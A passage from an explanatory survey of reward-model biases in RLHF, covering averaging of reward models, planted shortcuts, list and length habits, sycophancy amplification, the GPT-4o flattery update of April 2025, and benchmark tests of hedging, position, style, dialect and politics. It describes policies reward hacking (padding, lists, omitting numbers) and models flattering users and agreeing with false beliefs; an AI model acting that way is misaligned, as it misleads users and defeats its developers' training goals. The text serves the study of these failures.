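So far every model has learned from the same labels. Ramé and colleagues suggest combining reward models trained on different datasets, for example from different groups of raters. If each group has its own bias, the biases might cancel. This is a good objection, because whether a bias counts toward b or s² depends on which models one averages. One group's bias is shared by every model trained on that group's labels, but in an ensemble trained on many groups' labels it is part of the variation between models, which averaging reduces.

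Lin and colleagues illustrate the idea with a classifier for dogs, cows and camels. In its training images, cows stand on grass and camels have brown fur. The test image is a brown dog on grass. A model that relies on body shape and background gives the dog 0.4 and the cow 0.6. Another, which relies on shape and fur, gives the dog 0.4 and the camel 0.6. Both are wrong, but their average correctly favors the dog, with 0.4 against 0.3 for each of the others. If both models had relied on the background, the average would also have favored the cow.

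They then tested this on images of handwritten digits surrounded by 32 coloured patches. In training, the colour of every patch matched the digit. In the test images, each patch had a 70% chance of taking a random colour instead. A single small network classified 71.7% of these images correctly and an ensemble of 16 classified 86.8%. The networks had seen the same data and differed only in their random starting values, but each had come to rely on a different subset of the patches. In another version of the test, all 32 patches had the same colour, which left only one spurious feature to learn. A single network and the ensemble of 16 both scored 37.4%. A model that looked only at the colour and ignored the shape of the digit would score about 37%, because it would get the 30% of images with an intact link right, plus a tenth of the other 70% by luck.

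Averaging reward models trained on one preference dataset might give some protection if the data contain many weak spurious features and each model uses only a few of them, but it gives none against a feature that every model uses.

Zaman, Choshen and Srivastava (2023) studied the same question for weight averaging in *Fuse to Forget*. They fine-tuned copies of BERT, an older language model, to tell positive film reviews from negative ones. In part of each copy's training data, they planted a shortcut by adding artificial words whose presence or order gave away the label. When they averaged the weights of six copies, each with a different shortcut, the average followed almost none of the shortcuts and was slightly better on ordinary reviews than the individual copies. In another test, two copies shared one shortcut and each had one of its own. Their average kept the shared shortcut and lost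 the other two, with a small drop in accuracy.

Averaging had the same effect on memorised text. Zaman and colleagues fine-tuned three copies of another language model, GPT-2, on 3,000 news articles each, 1,000 of them shared by all three. On their measure, a model that has not been fine-tuned on an article scores 1, and a lower score means stronger memorisation. Each copy scored 0.22 on its own articles. The averaged model scored 0.66 on articles that only one copy was fine-tuned on and 0.24 on the shared ones. Averaging four copies widened the gap (0.76 against 0.24).

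A third experiment is closer to the situation with groups of raters. Zaman and colleagues trained one tweet classifier on data in which men had written 80% of the positive examples and women 80% of the negative ones, and another on data with the same imbalance between younger and older authors. Averaging the two classifiers' weights lowered the measured gender bias from 0.122 to 0.047 and the age bias from 0.185 to 0.063, and accuracy fell by less than a percentage point. But the researchers used the bias scores to choose the mixing proportions separately for each bias, so they had to know which biases to measure.

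An alternative to averaging is to train one model on the pooled data. On the tweets, this worked better than averaging for gender bias (0.033) and worse for age bias (0.099). Pooling helped because each dataset was balanced on the attribute that was skewed in the other. In the film review experiment it helped much less, because a marker word that reveals the label in one dataset still does so after pooling, and the single model learned most of the shortcuts. In the simplified theory of preference learning, the two approaches can be identical. The weights are proportional to μ, so if two groups of raters judge similar pairs and Σ is the same for both, averaging their models gives the same weights that one model would learn from the pooled labels.

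None of these experiments involved reward models, and most used planted shortcuts that were either present or absent. Raters' habits more often vary in degree, so a difference between groups is not enough to remove a bias. If one group's labels produce a bias of 0.5 towards padded answers and another's produce a bias of 0.1, the average of their models has a bias of 0.3, the value of b in this section's first example. Biases cancel fully only if they are in opposite directions, such as 0.3 and −0.3. If only one model in five has a bias of 0.3 and the others have none, the average still has a bias of 0.06.

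Averaging reward models is unlikely to remove a bias towards longer answers. Singhal and colleagues examined three datasets, including one of Stack Exchange votes, and the longer answer won more often in all of them. Some of that advantage may reflect better content, but an average of three models, one trained on each dataset, would still favour length. A bias found only among Stack Exchange voters would shrink to about a third of its size, because only one of the three models would learn it.

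## What did averaged reward models still reward, and why did training magnify it?

Eisenstein and colleagues looked for biases that remained in policies trained on ensembles. They averaged the scores of five separately pretrained reward models, the type of ensemble that had produced the largest gains. For comparison, they also trained a policy on each model alone. They then identified by hand five behaviors that distinguished the trained policies from both the starting policy and the preference data.

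### Five habits that the ensemble did not prevent

| Task | Change in the trained policy's answers | Pattern in the preference data |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant dialogue | Lists rise to about 50% of answers | Lists make up about 8% of preferred and of rejected answers |
| Reddit summaries | Length doubles | Preferred summaries are slightly longer |
| Reddit summaries | The longest stretch copied from the post doubles | Preferred summaries copy slightly more |
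| News summaries | Summaries become shorter | No preference data |
| News summaries | Fewer numbers appear | No preference data |

Unlike those for the other tasks, the reward models for news summaries learned from single examples, each labelled by whether a text supports a statement, rather than from raters' comparisons. A short summary without numbers makes fewer claims that could be wrong, so it is a safe way to score well. Eisenstein and colleagues suspect that every model gave short summaries high scores, which would explain why ensembles helped little on this task.

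On both summarising tasks, the policies trained on single reward models changed in the same direction as the policy trained on the ensemble. On the dialogues, the policies trained on three of the five single models also produced lists in about half of their answers, and adding the other two models to the average did not lower that share.

The researchers chose the five habits by hand, so the results show that such biases exist but not how common they are. The reward models were also small, at 770 million parameters each. The researchers did not ask readers whether the lists made the answers worse. They call the lists reward hacking because every model rewarded using them far more often than the data did. The case for reward hacking is clearer for news summaries that leave out the numbers.

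### Where did the preference for lists come from?

The preference data may partly explain the rewards for length and copying, since raters slightly favoured both. The reward for lists is harder to explain. If lists are equally common among preferred and rejected answers, raters must have chosen the list exactly half the time when only one answer was a list, because pairs of two lists add equally to both groups. A simple preference for lists in the labels would have made them more common among the preferred answers.

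An even split doesn't prove that raters were indifferent, though. Moya and colleagues showed in a theorem that a feature that wins half its comparisons still gets a positive weight if it tends to come with worse answers. Eisenstein and colleagues do not report whether the answers with lists in their data were worse.

*From Lists to Emojis* (2024) found that less than 1% biased data was enough to give a reward model a significant format bias. Both best-of-N sampling and repeated rounds of direct preference optimisation then exploited that bias, since changing an answer's format is usually easier than improving its content.

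Other preference data also tilt towards lists. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) examined 2,500 pairs from Skywork, a preference dataset used to train many open reward models. When only one of the two answers was structured as a list, raters chose it 65.5% of the time. The preference models in the study picked the structured answer in 89.5% of pairs written to differ mainly in structure. Some of this increase would appear even if a reward model had learned the raters' tilt exactly, because it would give lists a bonus of 0.64 and so score the list higher in every pair of otherwise equal answers.

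### Agreement far from the data

Eisenstein and colleagues explain the lists differently, without assuming biased labels. Earlier research found that ensembles estimate their uncertainty well near the decision boundary, where a choice could go either way, but underestimate it for examples far from the training data. Training can move the policy's answers into that region. If all the reward models extrapolate in the same wrong direction there, their scores agree, and a rule based on disagreement won't detect the error.

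Suppose, for example, that raters compared summaries of 25 to 35 words and slightly preferred the longer ones. Three reward models learn bonuses of 0.020, 0.025 and 0.030 for each extra word. Five extra words earn 0.10, 0.125 and 0.15, which may well be right. A policy that writes 80 words instead of 30 earns 1.0, 1.25 and 1.5. No rater has seen a summary of that length, and readers may find it tedious, but the models disagree only about the size of the bonus. Subtracting the standard deviation of about 0.2 from the mean still leaves a bonus of about 1.

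Separate pretraining did not prevent this, perhaps because the five models had the same architecture, learned from the same preference pairs, and were pretrained on text from the same source. Reward models can also keep biases from the language model they started from. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026), reward models built on two different language models still differed markedly after training on more than 630,000 preferences.

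It is plausible that the five models extrapolate in the same way, but Eisenstein and colleagues did not test this. A test would need to measure how far the answers formatted as lists are from the training data and how closely the models agree on them. Eisenstein and colleagues expect the same weakness in any method of estimating uncertainty that ignores distance from the training data.

Analyzing the scores more closely would not help either, as Afrin and Shihab prove with a substitution. If the true quality of every list were higher by some amount h, and every judge's error on lists were lower by h, the scores and the disagreement between judges would stay the same. The scores are therefore equally consistent with lists being better and with all the judges overrating them.

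Separating the two requires a measure of quality from outside the ensemble. Any noise in that measure looks just like an error that all the judges share, because the researcher subtracts the same noisy number from every judge's score. Afrin and Shihab propose using two outside measures with independent errors, such as an exact checker and a model from a different family.

### From a small bonus to a habit

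A shared error does little harm while the policy rarely produces the answers that benefit from it. Selection and training change that.

Under best-of-N, Afrin and Shihab limit the damage with a bound. Compared with picking the truly best of K answers, picking the one with the highest average score loses, in expectation, at most

2 · √(2v · log K)

in quality, where v measures the spread of the averaged error across answers to the same prompt. An error that raises every answer to a prompt equally doesn't matter, since it can't change which one wins. Going from 16 answers to 256 doubles log K and raises the bound by about 41%. This is a ceiling that assumes well-behaved errors, and the actual loss may be much smaller.

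Best-of-N can return a list only if at least one of the N answers is a list. If 8% of the policy's answers are lists, best-of-16 can return a list for at most 74% of prompts, even if the reward model ranks every list above every other answer.

Training with a KL penalty has no such limit. The optimal policy is proportional to the starting policy times exp(r/β), so a feature that adds a fixed bonus to the reward multiplies its odds by exp(bonus/β). With a bonus of 0.5 for lists and β = 0.2, the factor is e^2.5, or about 12. Odds of 8 to 92 become odds of about 106 to 100, and the share of lists rises from 8% to about 51%. A lower price of moving has a dramatic effect:

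| β | Factor on the odds | Share of lists after training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 | 13% |
| 0.5 | 2.7 | 19% |
| 0.2 | 12 | 51% |
| 0.1 | 148 | 93% |

These numbers were chosen to match the 50% in the dialogue experiment. They illustrate the formula but do not reproduce the experiment, because Eisenstein and colleagues did not report a value for the list bonus. Their KL penalty was also weaker, with β = 0.05. With that penalty, the formula needs a bonus of only about 0.12 to raise 8% to 50%, which corresponds to raters choosing the list in 53% of otherwise equal pairs.

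Such a tilt would be hard to see. If lists fall at random on either side of a pair, it would put them in about 8.4% of preferred answers and 7.6% of rejected ones, and both round to 8%. Training may therefore have magnified a tilt too slight to notice, which would explain the puzzle without shared extrapolation. The published figures are consistent with either explanation.

Real training also falls short of the optimum. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) compared PPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm that Eisenstein and colleagues used, with the best reward any policy could reach at the same KL divergence. PPO's reward was well below that limit, while best-of-N came close. A policy that falls short of the formula's optimum would need a larger bonus for half its responses to be lists.

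Monteiro Paes and colleagues also derive how much true reward a policy loses by training on a flawed reward model. The reward model's error enters their expression as exp(error/β), where β is the weight of the KL penalty, so the effect of a given error grows exponentially as the penalty weakens. They also prove that as the number of reward models n grows, the policy trained on their mean approaches the policy that the true reward would produce, and the gap shrinks like 1/√n. But the proof assumes that the models' errors average to zero for every answer, which rules out a shared bias. They leave systematic bias to future work.

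### When raters reward agreement

The same formula applies to habits more harmful than using lists. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) trace one of these, sycophancy, from the raters to the trained policy. Suppose a user asks whether muscle turns into fat without exercise and adds that it probably does. Some responses will agree with the user and others will correct the mistake.

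Only comparisons between an agreeing answer and a correcting one can create a gap between the rewards of the two groups. For each such pair, let P be the share of raters who choose the agreeing answer, and let B be the average of the log-odds, log(P / (1 − P)), over all these pairs. If the Bradley-Terry model describes the raters correctly and there are unlimited labels, the mean reward of agreeing answers will be exactly B higher than that of correcting answers.

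B can be negative even if raters usually choose agreement. Suppose that in nine out of ten pairs, 60% of raters pick the agreeing answer, but in the tenth, where the agreeing answer is absurd, only 2% do. Raters then choose agreement in 54% of comparisons, yet B is about −0.02 because the lopsided pair has such a large effect in log-odds.

If the Bradley-Terry model doesn't fit the raters exactly, B has to clear a margin before it guarantees a reward gap:

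B > ε / (δ(1 − δ))

Here ε is the average error in the reward model's predicted probabilities for these pairs, and all the probabilities lie between δ and 1 − δ. With ε = 0.02 and δ = 0.1, the margin is 0.22, about the same as when 55.5% of raters choose agreement in every pair.

The bias is towards answers that agree with what the user seems to believe, so a dataset with equal numbers of prompts from both sides of a political question can still contain it. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers, since that person may hold the mistaken belief in the prompt.

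The gap in mean reward between agreeing and correcting answers doesn't always predict whether training will make agreement more common. Let m₁ be the average of exp(r/β) over the starting policy's agreeing answers, where r is the reward and β is the strength of the KL penalty, and let m₀ be the same average over its correcting answers. Training multiplies the odds of agreement by m₁/m₀, so agreement becomes more common exactly when m₁ is larger than m₀. With a strong KL penalty, the group with the higher mean reward becomes more common. With a weak one, the few answers with the highest rewards dominate the averages, so the group with the lower mean reward can become more common instead.

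Suppose every agreeing answer scores 1. Of the correcting answers, 90% score 0 and the other 10%, which explain the mistake very well, score 4. The agreeing answers have a higher mean score, 1 against 0.4. At β = 4, the ratio m₁/m₀ is 1.10 and training makes agreement more common. At β = 1, the ratio is 0.43 and agreement becomes rarer. Weakening the penalty thus favors the kind of answer with the highest top scores, which worsens the bias toward lists and padding but may help good corrections. Best-of-N has a similar effect, but it depends only on how the answers rank.

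Shapira and colleagues add that a starting policy that assigns high probability to the correct facts is nearly immune, because it hardly ever agrees with the user's mistake. This holds only if agreement is very rare, since multiplying the odds by 12 raises a 1% chance of agreement to 11%.

### A minimal penalty

To stop the increase, Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward of every answer that agrees with a false belief:

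penalty = β · log(m₁/m₀), or zero if m₁ is smaller than m₀

In the example with β = 4, the penalty is 0.37, which keeps agreement exactly at its starting rate. A penalty equal to the difference in mean reward, 0.6, would push agreement below that rate. Of all the policies that agree with false beliefs no more often than the starting policy, the 0.37 penalty yields the one closest in KL divergence to the policy that ordinary training would have produced, so it preserves as much as possible of what training taught. It does not remove any sycophancy that the starting policy already had.

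The penalty requires a way to detect agreement during training and to identify which prompts contain a false belief. Agreement can be subtle, for example when an answer includes only the facts that suit the user, and a policy trained against an imperfect detector may learn to evade it. Calculating a separate penalty for each prompt also takes too much computation, so the researchers suggest a single value for all prompts with false beliefs. They did not test the correction, but they cite earlier work by Papadatos and Freedman, who reduced sycophancy under best-of-N by subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward.

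### Does the reward gap predict the change?

Shapira and colleagues tested the part of the argument that links the reward to the policy. They used factual questions in which the user either adds a wrong guess or challenges the assistant's answer with "Are you sure?". For each prompt they generated 128 answers, telling the model to support the user's view in half of them and to be accurate in the other half. They scored the answers with three open reward models of 0.4 to 7 billion parameters.

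The agreeing answers had the higher mean reward on roughly 30–40% of prompts, so the reward models favoured correction on most prompts. The instructions may have changed the style of the answers as well as their content. Answers written to support the user probably sound warmer and more certain, and the researchers did not control for tone or length, so some of the measured gap could be a preference for that style.

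They then split the prompts by the sign of the gap and applied best-of-N to a different language model. As N grew, sycophantic answers became more common on the prompts where the reward favoured agreement and less common on the others, as the theory predicts. This is less surprising because the same reward model measured the gap and selected the answers, but it does show that a gap measured on one model's answers carries over to another's. The second language model was also more sycophantic after PPO training.

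Shapira and colleagues did not measure B for the people who labelled the reward models' training data, so the claim that those people's bias caused the gaps depends on the theory rather than the experiments.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI has described a case in which a new source of human feedback probably helped make a model more sycophantic. On 24 and 25 April 2025 it rolled out an update to GPT-4o, then one of the models behind ChatGPT. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI wrote that the updated model flattered users, validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI noticed the problem by 27 April, changed the model's standing instructions that night to limit the damage, and began restoring the previous version the next day.

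OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, each with its own weight. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT answers, and changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately. According to OpenAI, the changes together reduced the weight of its main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy down. It also said that users' ratings sometimes favour agreeable answers. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published a few days earlier, the company said that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

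A small change in weights can have this effect. OpenAI has not published its weights, so these numbers are invented. Suppose the primary signal scores a flattering answer 0.4 lower than a frank one, and the thumbs signal scores it 0.6 higher. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, flattery lowers the combined score by 0.20. With equal weights, it raises the score by 0.10. If 10% of the starting policy's answers are flattering and β = 0.1, then 1.5% of the optimal policy's answers are flattering under the first weights and 23% under the second.

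This is also a form of averaging, but of signals rather than reward models. Mixing a signal that penalises flattery with one that rewards it can cancel the bias, but only at suitable weights.

The explanation is OpenAI's own early assessment, and the company did not publish an experiment that separates the effect of the thumbs signal from that of the other changes. OpenAI was more specific about how the problem got through testing. It had no pre-release check for sycophancy, and its general evaluations and a trial with a small number of users both looked good. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because the users in the trial liked it. Such trials track thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes, among other measures, so part of the evidence for releasing the model came from the same kind of feedback that had helped to train it.

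## Which biases do current reward models show?

A reward model can score well on a broad benchmark and still have a bias that only a dedicated test reveals, just as OpenAI's general evaluations missed GPT-4o's flattery. Fein and colleagues built tests for biases involving length, hedging, agreement with the user, the order of answer options, and familiar writing style, and ran them on five open reward models.

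Three of the models belong to the Skywork-Reward-V2 series. They share a training procedure but start from different language models, an 8-billion-parameter Llama and two sizes of Qwen. The AllenAI model, also recent, starts from the same Llama. The oldest model, from 2023, starts from DeBERTa, an earlier language model. On RewardBench2, which tests whether a reward model scores a good answer above bad ones, accuracy ranged from 26.4% for the DeBERTa model to 89.4% for Skywork-Llama-8B, which led the public leaderboard at the time.

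Almost all the tests use questions with known answers, such as school maths, exam questions and general knowledge. This lets the researchers say in advance how an unbiased reward model would score each answer. The table gives the results for length, hedging and agreement.

| Reward model | Short right answer beats wrong one | Padded right answer beats wrong one | Accuracy lost when the right answer hedges | Agrees with user's wrong answer | Agrees with user's right answer |
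|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | 9.4 points | 63.3% | 60.2% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 30.6 points | 43.1% | 84.0% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 23.1 points | 23.7% | 95.9% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 22.6 points | 58.3% | 99.6% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 27.1 points | 30.8% | 89.3% |

### Length

The length test uses the padded maths answers that the pencil example came from. Each question has a short right answer, a padded right answer and a wrong answer of about 184 words, roughly as long as the short right one. The reward model compares each right answer with the wrong one. If length made no difference, it would choose the right answer equally often in both comparisons.

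The DeBERTa reward model shows the well-known bias toward longer answers. Its accuracy is no better than chance when the correct answer is short, and padding that answer raises accuracy by 34 points. The gain comes from detecting which answer is longer, not from mathematical skill.

The four newer models have the opposite problem, and padding the right answer lowers their accuracy by 7.5 to 25 points. AllenAI-Llama-8B ranks the wrong answer higher in 19% of cases when the right answer is short, and in 44% when the right answer is padded to more than twice the wrong one's length. The developers of these models had curated their training data to remove the preference for long answers, and Fein and colleagues conclude that this can overcorrect. The explanation is plausible, but they did not test it by training the same model with and without the curation. Part of the drop may also come from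 clumsy writing or mistakes added by the small language model that wrote the padded answers.

The newer models don't penalise length in general. On RewardBench2, all five models tend to give longer answers higher scores, with a rank correlation of 0.61 for DeBERTa and between 0.27 and 0.47 for the others. These figures pool answers to different prompts, some of which need long answers. When each model scored 64 answers to the same open-ended prompt, the average correlation was 0.17 for DeBERTa, −0.06 for AllenAI-Llama-8B, and between 0.07 and 0.13 for the Skywork models. On maths prompts, it was 0.30 for DeBERTa and almost zero for the rest.

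Skywork-Llama-8B slightly favours longer answers to open requests but marks down padding in maths. A single figure for length bias would hide this difference, and a flat penalty on length would worsen the maths result. Averaging the four newer models would probably preserve their shared error on padded maths answers. Adding DeBERTa might offset some of that error, but it would also add a model that can't tell right answers from wrong ones.

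### Hedging

For this test, Fein and colleagues wrote each answer in two ways. The direct version begins "The answer is", and the hedged version begins "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is". With C for a correct answer, I for an incorrect one and U for the hedge, they want the rewards to follow this order:

r(C) ≥ r(C + U) ≥ r(I + U) ≥ r(I)

A direct right answer may score higher than a hedged right answer because it is more useful. But a hedged right answer should still score higher than a wrong answer, and a hedged wrong answer should score higher than a direct wrong answer because it misleads the reader less.

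All five models lose accuracy, by an average of 22.6 percentage points, when the right answer hedges and the wrong one doesn't. DeBERTa loses least, but its accuracy was already low. Skywork-Llama-8B, the leaderboard's top model, scored the hedged right answer above the direct wrong one on only 26.5% of the multiple-choice maths questions.

When both answers were wrong, Skywork-Llama-8B scored the hedged one higher in 0.7% of maths pairs and in at most 10% of pairs on any other benchmark. The only result above 50% was AllenAI-Llama-8B's 62.6% on a set of general-knowledge questions.

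Skywork-Llama-8B's preference for confidence also depends little on whether it ranks the answers correctly. It scored the direct version of the right answer above the hedged one on 99.7% of the exam questions it ranked correctly and 98.6% of those it got wrong. In contrast, AllenAI-Llama-8B scored the direct version higher on 84.6% of the general-knowledge questions it ranked correctly and only 23.5% of those it got wrong.

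In a related test, Fein and colleagues added "confidence: low", "confidence: medium" or "confidence: high" to each right answer and checked which label the reward model scored highest. A well-calibrated model would score "high" above the other labels mainly on questions it gets right. The correlation between the top-scoring label and correctness was highest for Skywork-Llama-8B, at 0.35, and was about zero for DeBERTa.

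A steady penalty for hedging can nearly eliminate it during training. In an invented example, 30% of the starting policy's answers hedge, hedging lowers the reward by 0.5 points, and β is 0.2. The optimal policy then hedges in 3.4% of its answers, whether or not the others are right. The test uses a single stock phrase, so it doesn't show how the models would score a detailed answer that expresses doubt about one step.

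### Agreement with the user

To test sycophancy, Fein and colleagues added a guess to the question, such as "I think the answer is Paris". They kept only questions that the reward model answered correctly without the guess, because a model that doesn't know the answer may reasonably defer to the user. On the remaining questions, an unbiased model would agree with every right guess and no wrong ones.

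Agreement with wrong guesses ranged from 23.7% to 63.3%. The four newer models all did better than DeBERTa, though AllenAI-Llama-8B only barely.

DeBERTa's results look less like deference than the other models' do. It agreed with the user's right answer only 60.2% of the time, even though it had chosen that answer before the user said anything. It agrees about 60% of the time whether the user is right or wrong, so part of its apparent sycophancy is probably instability, meaning that any extra sentence may change its choice. AllenAI-Llama-8B is a clearer case of deference because it almost always accepts a right guess and accepts a wrong one more than half the time. A control in which the user adds an irrelevant remark would help separate deference from instability.

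The rate of agreement with wrong guesses varied greatly by subject. For Skywork-Llama-8B, it was 51.0% on the maths questions and 11.7% on the general-knowledge questions. For AllenAI-Llama-8B, it was 75.6% and 26.5%. The test covers only agreement with a stated answer, not praise, reassurance or approval of the user's conduct.

### Position

The order of the options in a question shouldn't affect the score of an answer. Fein and colleagues tested this by placing the right option at A, B, C and D in turn and measuring the reward models' accuracy at each position. They report deviations of 2 to 28% across positions, although their detailed results include smaller ones. The standard deviation was 27.7 points for DeBERTa on maths and 0.8 points for Skywork-Llama-8B on exam questions.

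Another test listed the options in an ordinary sentence and had the assistant name one. DeBERTa was more accurate when the right option came last, but all four newer models were more accurate when it came first, so averaging the newer models would probably not remove this error either. For Skywork-Llama-8B, the accuracy gap between first and last place was 24.3 points on maths and zero on a mixed set of reasoning tasks. Reward models rarely train on multiple-choice questions, but users often ask an assistant to choose between options, and a policy could learn the same bias from the reward.

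### Familiar style

Reward models may also favour answers that resemble the writing of particular language models. To measure this, Fein and colleagues calculated the probability that a language model assigns to each answer, per byte of text. Some answers are so ordinary that they are probable under every language model, so they subtracted the median of the other models' values. A positive result means that the answer resembles this model's writing more than the others'. They did this for ten language models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, using 4,800 answers to real user prompts, and correlated the results with the reward.

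The correlations are weak. Their absolute values average between 0.08 and 0.12 for each reward model, so style accounts for about 1% of the variation in how the answers rank. Some individual correlations are stronger, up to 0.37 between Skywork-Qwen-0.6B and the style of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which accounts for about 14%.

All five reward models, including the three that aren't built on a Qwen model, give higher scores to answers that resemble the writing of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with correlations from 0.18 to 0.37. Averaging the five would therefore keep this preference.

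It is less clear that the preference is a bias. Fein and colleagues describe the rewards as contaminated by style, but a correlation would also appear if the better answers happened to be written in a style like Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's. The Skywork models give lower scores to answers that resemble the writing of Llama 2, which may be a reasonable judgement of quality, since Llama 2 is an older and weaker model. DeBERTa, which dates from the same year as Llama 2, gives such answers higher scores. Comparing pairs of answers with the same content in different styles would be a better test.

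### Biases along one direction

Fein and colleagues put length, hedging and position in one group, and sycophancy and style in another, based on how the reward model represents each feature. For each answer, a reward model computes a long list of numbers, called activations, and its final layer calculates the score from them. A feature lies along one direction if a single weighted sum of these numbers shows whether an answer has it. Developers can then subtract that component and leave the rest unchanged, which takes little computation. This correction only works well if the direction carries little else that the reward model needs.

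To check the grouping, they trained a simple classifier to tell, for example, padded answers from short ones using the reward model's activations. They measured it with AUC, the probability that it ranks a random padded answer above a random short one, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. They then removed the direction that the classifier had used and trained a new classifier. For length, AUC fell from 0.996 to 0.509 in AllenAI-Llama-8B, so one direction held nearly all the information that such a classifier could use. In Skywork-Qwen-0.6B, it fell only from 1.000 to 0.770, which suggests that this small model represents length along several directions.

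For sycophancy, the classifier had to distinguish agreement with a wrong claim from agreement with a right one. Its AUC was between 0.49 and 0.77 before the agreement direction was removed. The reward models seem to represent both kinds of agreement in much the same way, so a correction that suppresses one also suppresses the other. In Skywork-Qwen-8B, removing the agreement direction cut agreement with wrong guesses on the reasoning tasks from 36.5% to 16.0%, but it also cut how often the model corrected its own mistake when the user gave the right answer, from 57.0% to 16.8%.

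The evidence that style is a complex bias is weaker. Its AUC started between 0.66 and 0.85, and for four of the five models it fell to about 0.54 after one removal. The AUC for position bias in DeBERTa, which Fein and colleagues class as simple, fell similarly, from 0.653 to 0.516. They also call style complex because it mixes with an answer's content and varies with the prompt, which seems right but is harder to measure.

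### Formatting

*From Lists to Emojis* (2024) measured formatting bias, which Fein and colleagues did not test. For each pattern, such as bold text, it paired 200 answers containing the pattern with versions that had the pattern removed. A reward model that ignored formatting would choose the formatted version half the time. That standard may be a little strict, because removing a list can make an answer harder to read.

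| Model | Bold | List | Emoji | Link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo as a judge | 89.5% | 75.8% | 86.8% | 87.3% |
| ArmoRM | 98.0% | 50.5% | 55.0% | 27.0% |
| FsfairX | 95.5% | 68.5% | 15.0% | 64.5% |
| OffsetBias-RM | 77.5% | 84.0% | 28.0% | 62.0% |

All four of these models favored bold text, as did six of the seven in the study, so most ensembles built from them would reward it. Some models favored emojis and others didn't, so averaging would weaken that preference. ArmoRM was nearly neutral on lists, possibly because it scores several qualities of an answer separately, but it had the strongest preference for bold among the four. OffsetBias-RM is a version of FsfairX trained further on data meant to remove other biases. After that training, the preference for bold was weaker, but the preference for lists had grown from 68.5% to 84.0%.

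The same researchers deleted every pair containing bold text or lists from a training set, then added a few biased pairs. The resulting reward model chose lists 51% of the time with no biased pairs, 71.5% when they made up 0.14% of the data (at most about 100 pairs), and 77.5% when they made up 0.7%.

These models are old, and the figures may not hold for reward models released since. But Bharadwaj and colleagues measured a strong preference for structured answers in 2025, which suggests that format bias still existed then.

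### Dialect

Biases can also make models serve some people worse than others. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested how 17 reward models handle African American Language (AAL), a variety of English that many Black people in the United States and Canada speak. They compared it with the variety usually treated as standard, which they call White Mainstream English. They used hand-written rules to translate 1,843 prompts from the original RewardBench into AAL, along with a better and a worse answer to each. If the translations preserve the meaning, an unbiased reward model should be equally accurate on both versions.

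All 17 reward models were less accurate on text in African American Language than in mainstream English. Accuracy fell by an average of 4 percentage points and at most 7, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 models. When a user asked for a partner's iPhone PIN in mainstream English, one model gave a higher score to a refusal. When the user wrote "What my partner iPhone PIN?", it gave a higher score to an answer that supplied a PIN.

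Mire and colleagues compared the scores that reward models gave the same answers in African American Language (AAL) and mainstream English. All 17 models scored the mainstream version higher, by 0.44 to 1.03 standard deviations. But when they repeated the comparison on 2,365 pairs of texts written by people, mostly tweets, nine models scored AAL higher, six scored mainstream English higher, and two showed no significant difference.

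Both datasets have weaknesses. The texts written by people had no prompts, so the reward models scored them without context. The translation rules can produce unnatural text. Students who speak AAL rated one set of rules 4.69 out of 5 for preserving meaning but only 3.01 for naturalness. One translated answer contains "uploat" for "upload", which a reward model might treat as a typo. Unnatural text is less of a problem for the accuracy result because both answers in a pair contain the same kind of changes, though it could still make them harder to compare.

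The models also scored mainstream replies higher when the user had written in AAL, by 0.34 to 0.85 standard deviations. This gap was only slightly smaller than the one for prompts in mainstream English. A policy trained on these rewards would learn to answer AAL in mainstream English. That may not be a fault, since Mire and colleagues cite a study in which AAL speakers rated a chatbot that used AAL as less trustworthy than one that used standard English. The lower accuracy is more clearly a fault, because it means the reward more often favours the worse answer for these users.

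### Values and politics

*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* studies reward models' preferences about what matters in life. The researchers had a reward model score every token in its vocabulary as an answer to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Earlier work found that a reward model built on Google's Gemma scored versions of "Love" highest, while one built on Llama scored versions of "Freedom" highest, although the same developer trained both on the same preference data.

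To measure this more broadly, they tested ten leading reward models on 54 versions of the question, half of which asked for the worst thing. They compared the scores the models gave to two lists of words from psychology, one about individual achievement ("success", "skills") and one about relationships ("love", "friends"). The Llama-based models ranked the achievement words higher and the relationship words lower than the Gemma-based models did. The difference was about 0.4 standard deviations, a medium effect, and it reversed for questions about the worst thing.

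The researchers also trained their own reward models on the same data with the same settings, changing only the starting language model. With about 77,000 preference pairs, the gap between the Llama-based and Gemma-based reward models narrowed during the first third of training and then stayed the same. In another set of runs, it mostly closed with about 100,000 pairs, but a reward model built on Qwen remained different from both after the same amount of data. The earlier finding that a gap persists after more than 630,000 preferences may overstate how durable the bias is, because those models were trained with a method that deliberately preserves part of the original language model.

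The method measures differences between reward models and can't show which one, if any, is neutral. Averaging a Llama-based and a Gemma-based model would give a compromise between the effects of their pretraining, which may still differ from what the raters value. The scores cover only one-word answers, though the researchers cite work that found similar patterns in longer ones.

Reward models also lean politically. *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* (2024) reports that every open reward model it examined scored left-leaning statements higher than right-leaning ones. The researchers then trained reward models on truthfulness datasets with explicitly political content removed, and still found higher scores for left-leaning statements in 11 of 12 cases. The gap usually grew with model size. *Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025), a study of controversial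 topics, found that reward models matched the opinions of several demographic groups poorly and could systematically reward harmful stereotypes. Prompting the models to reflect a particular group's preferences was not enough to fix this.

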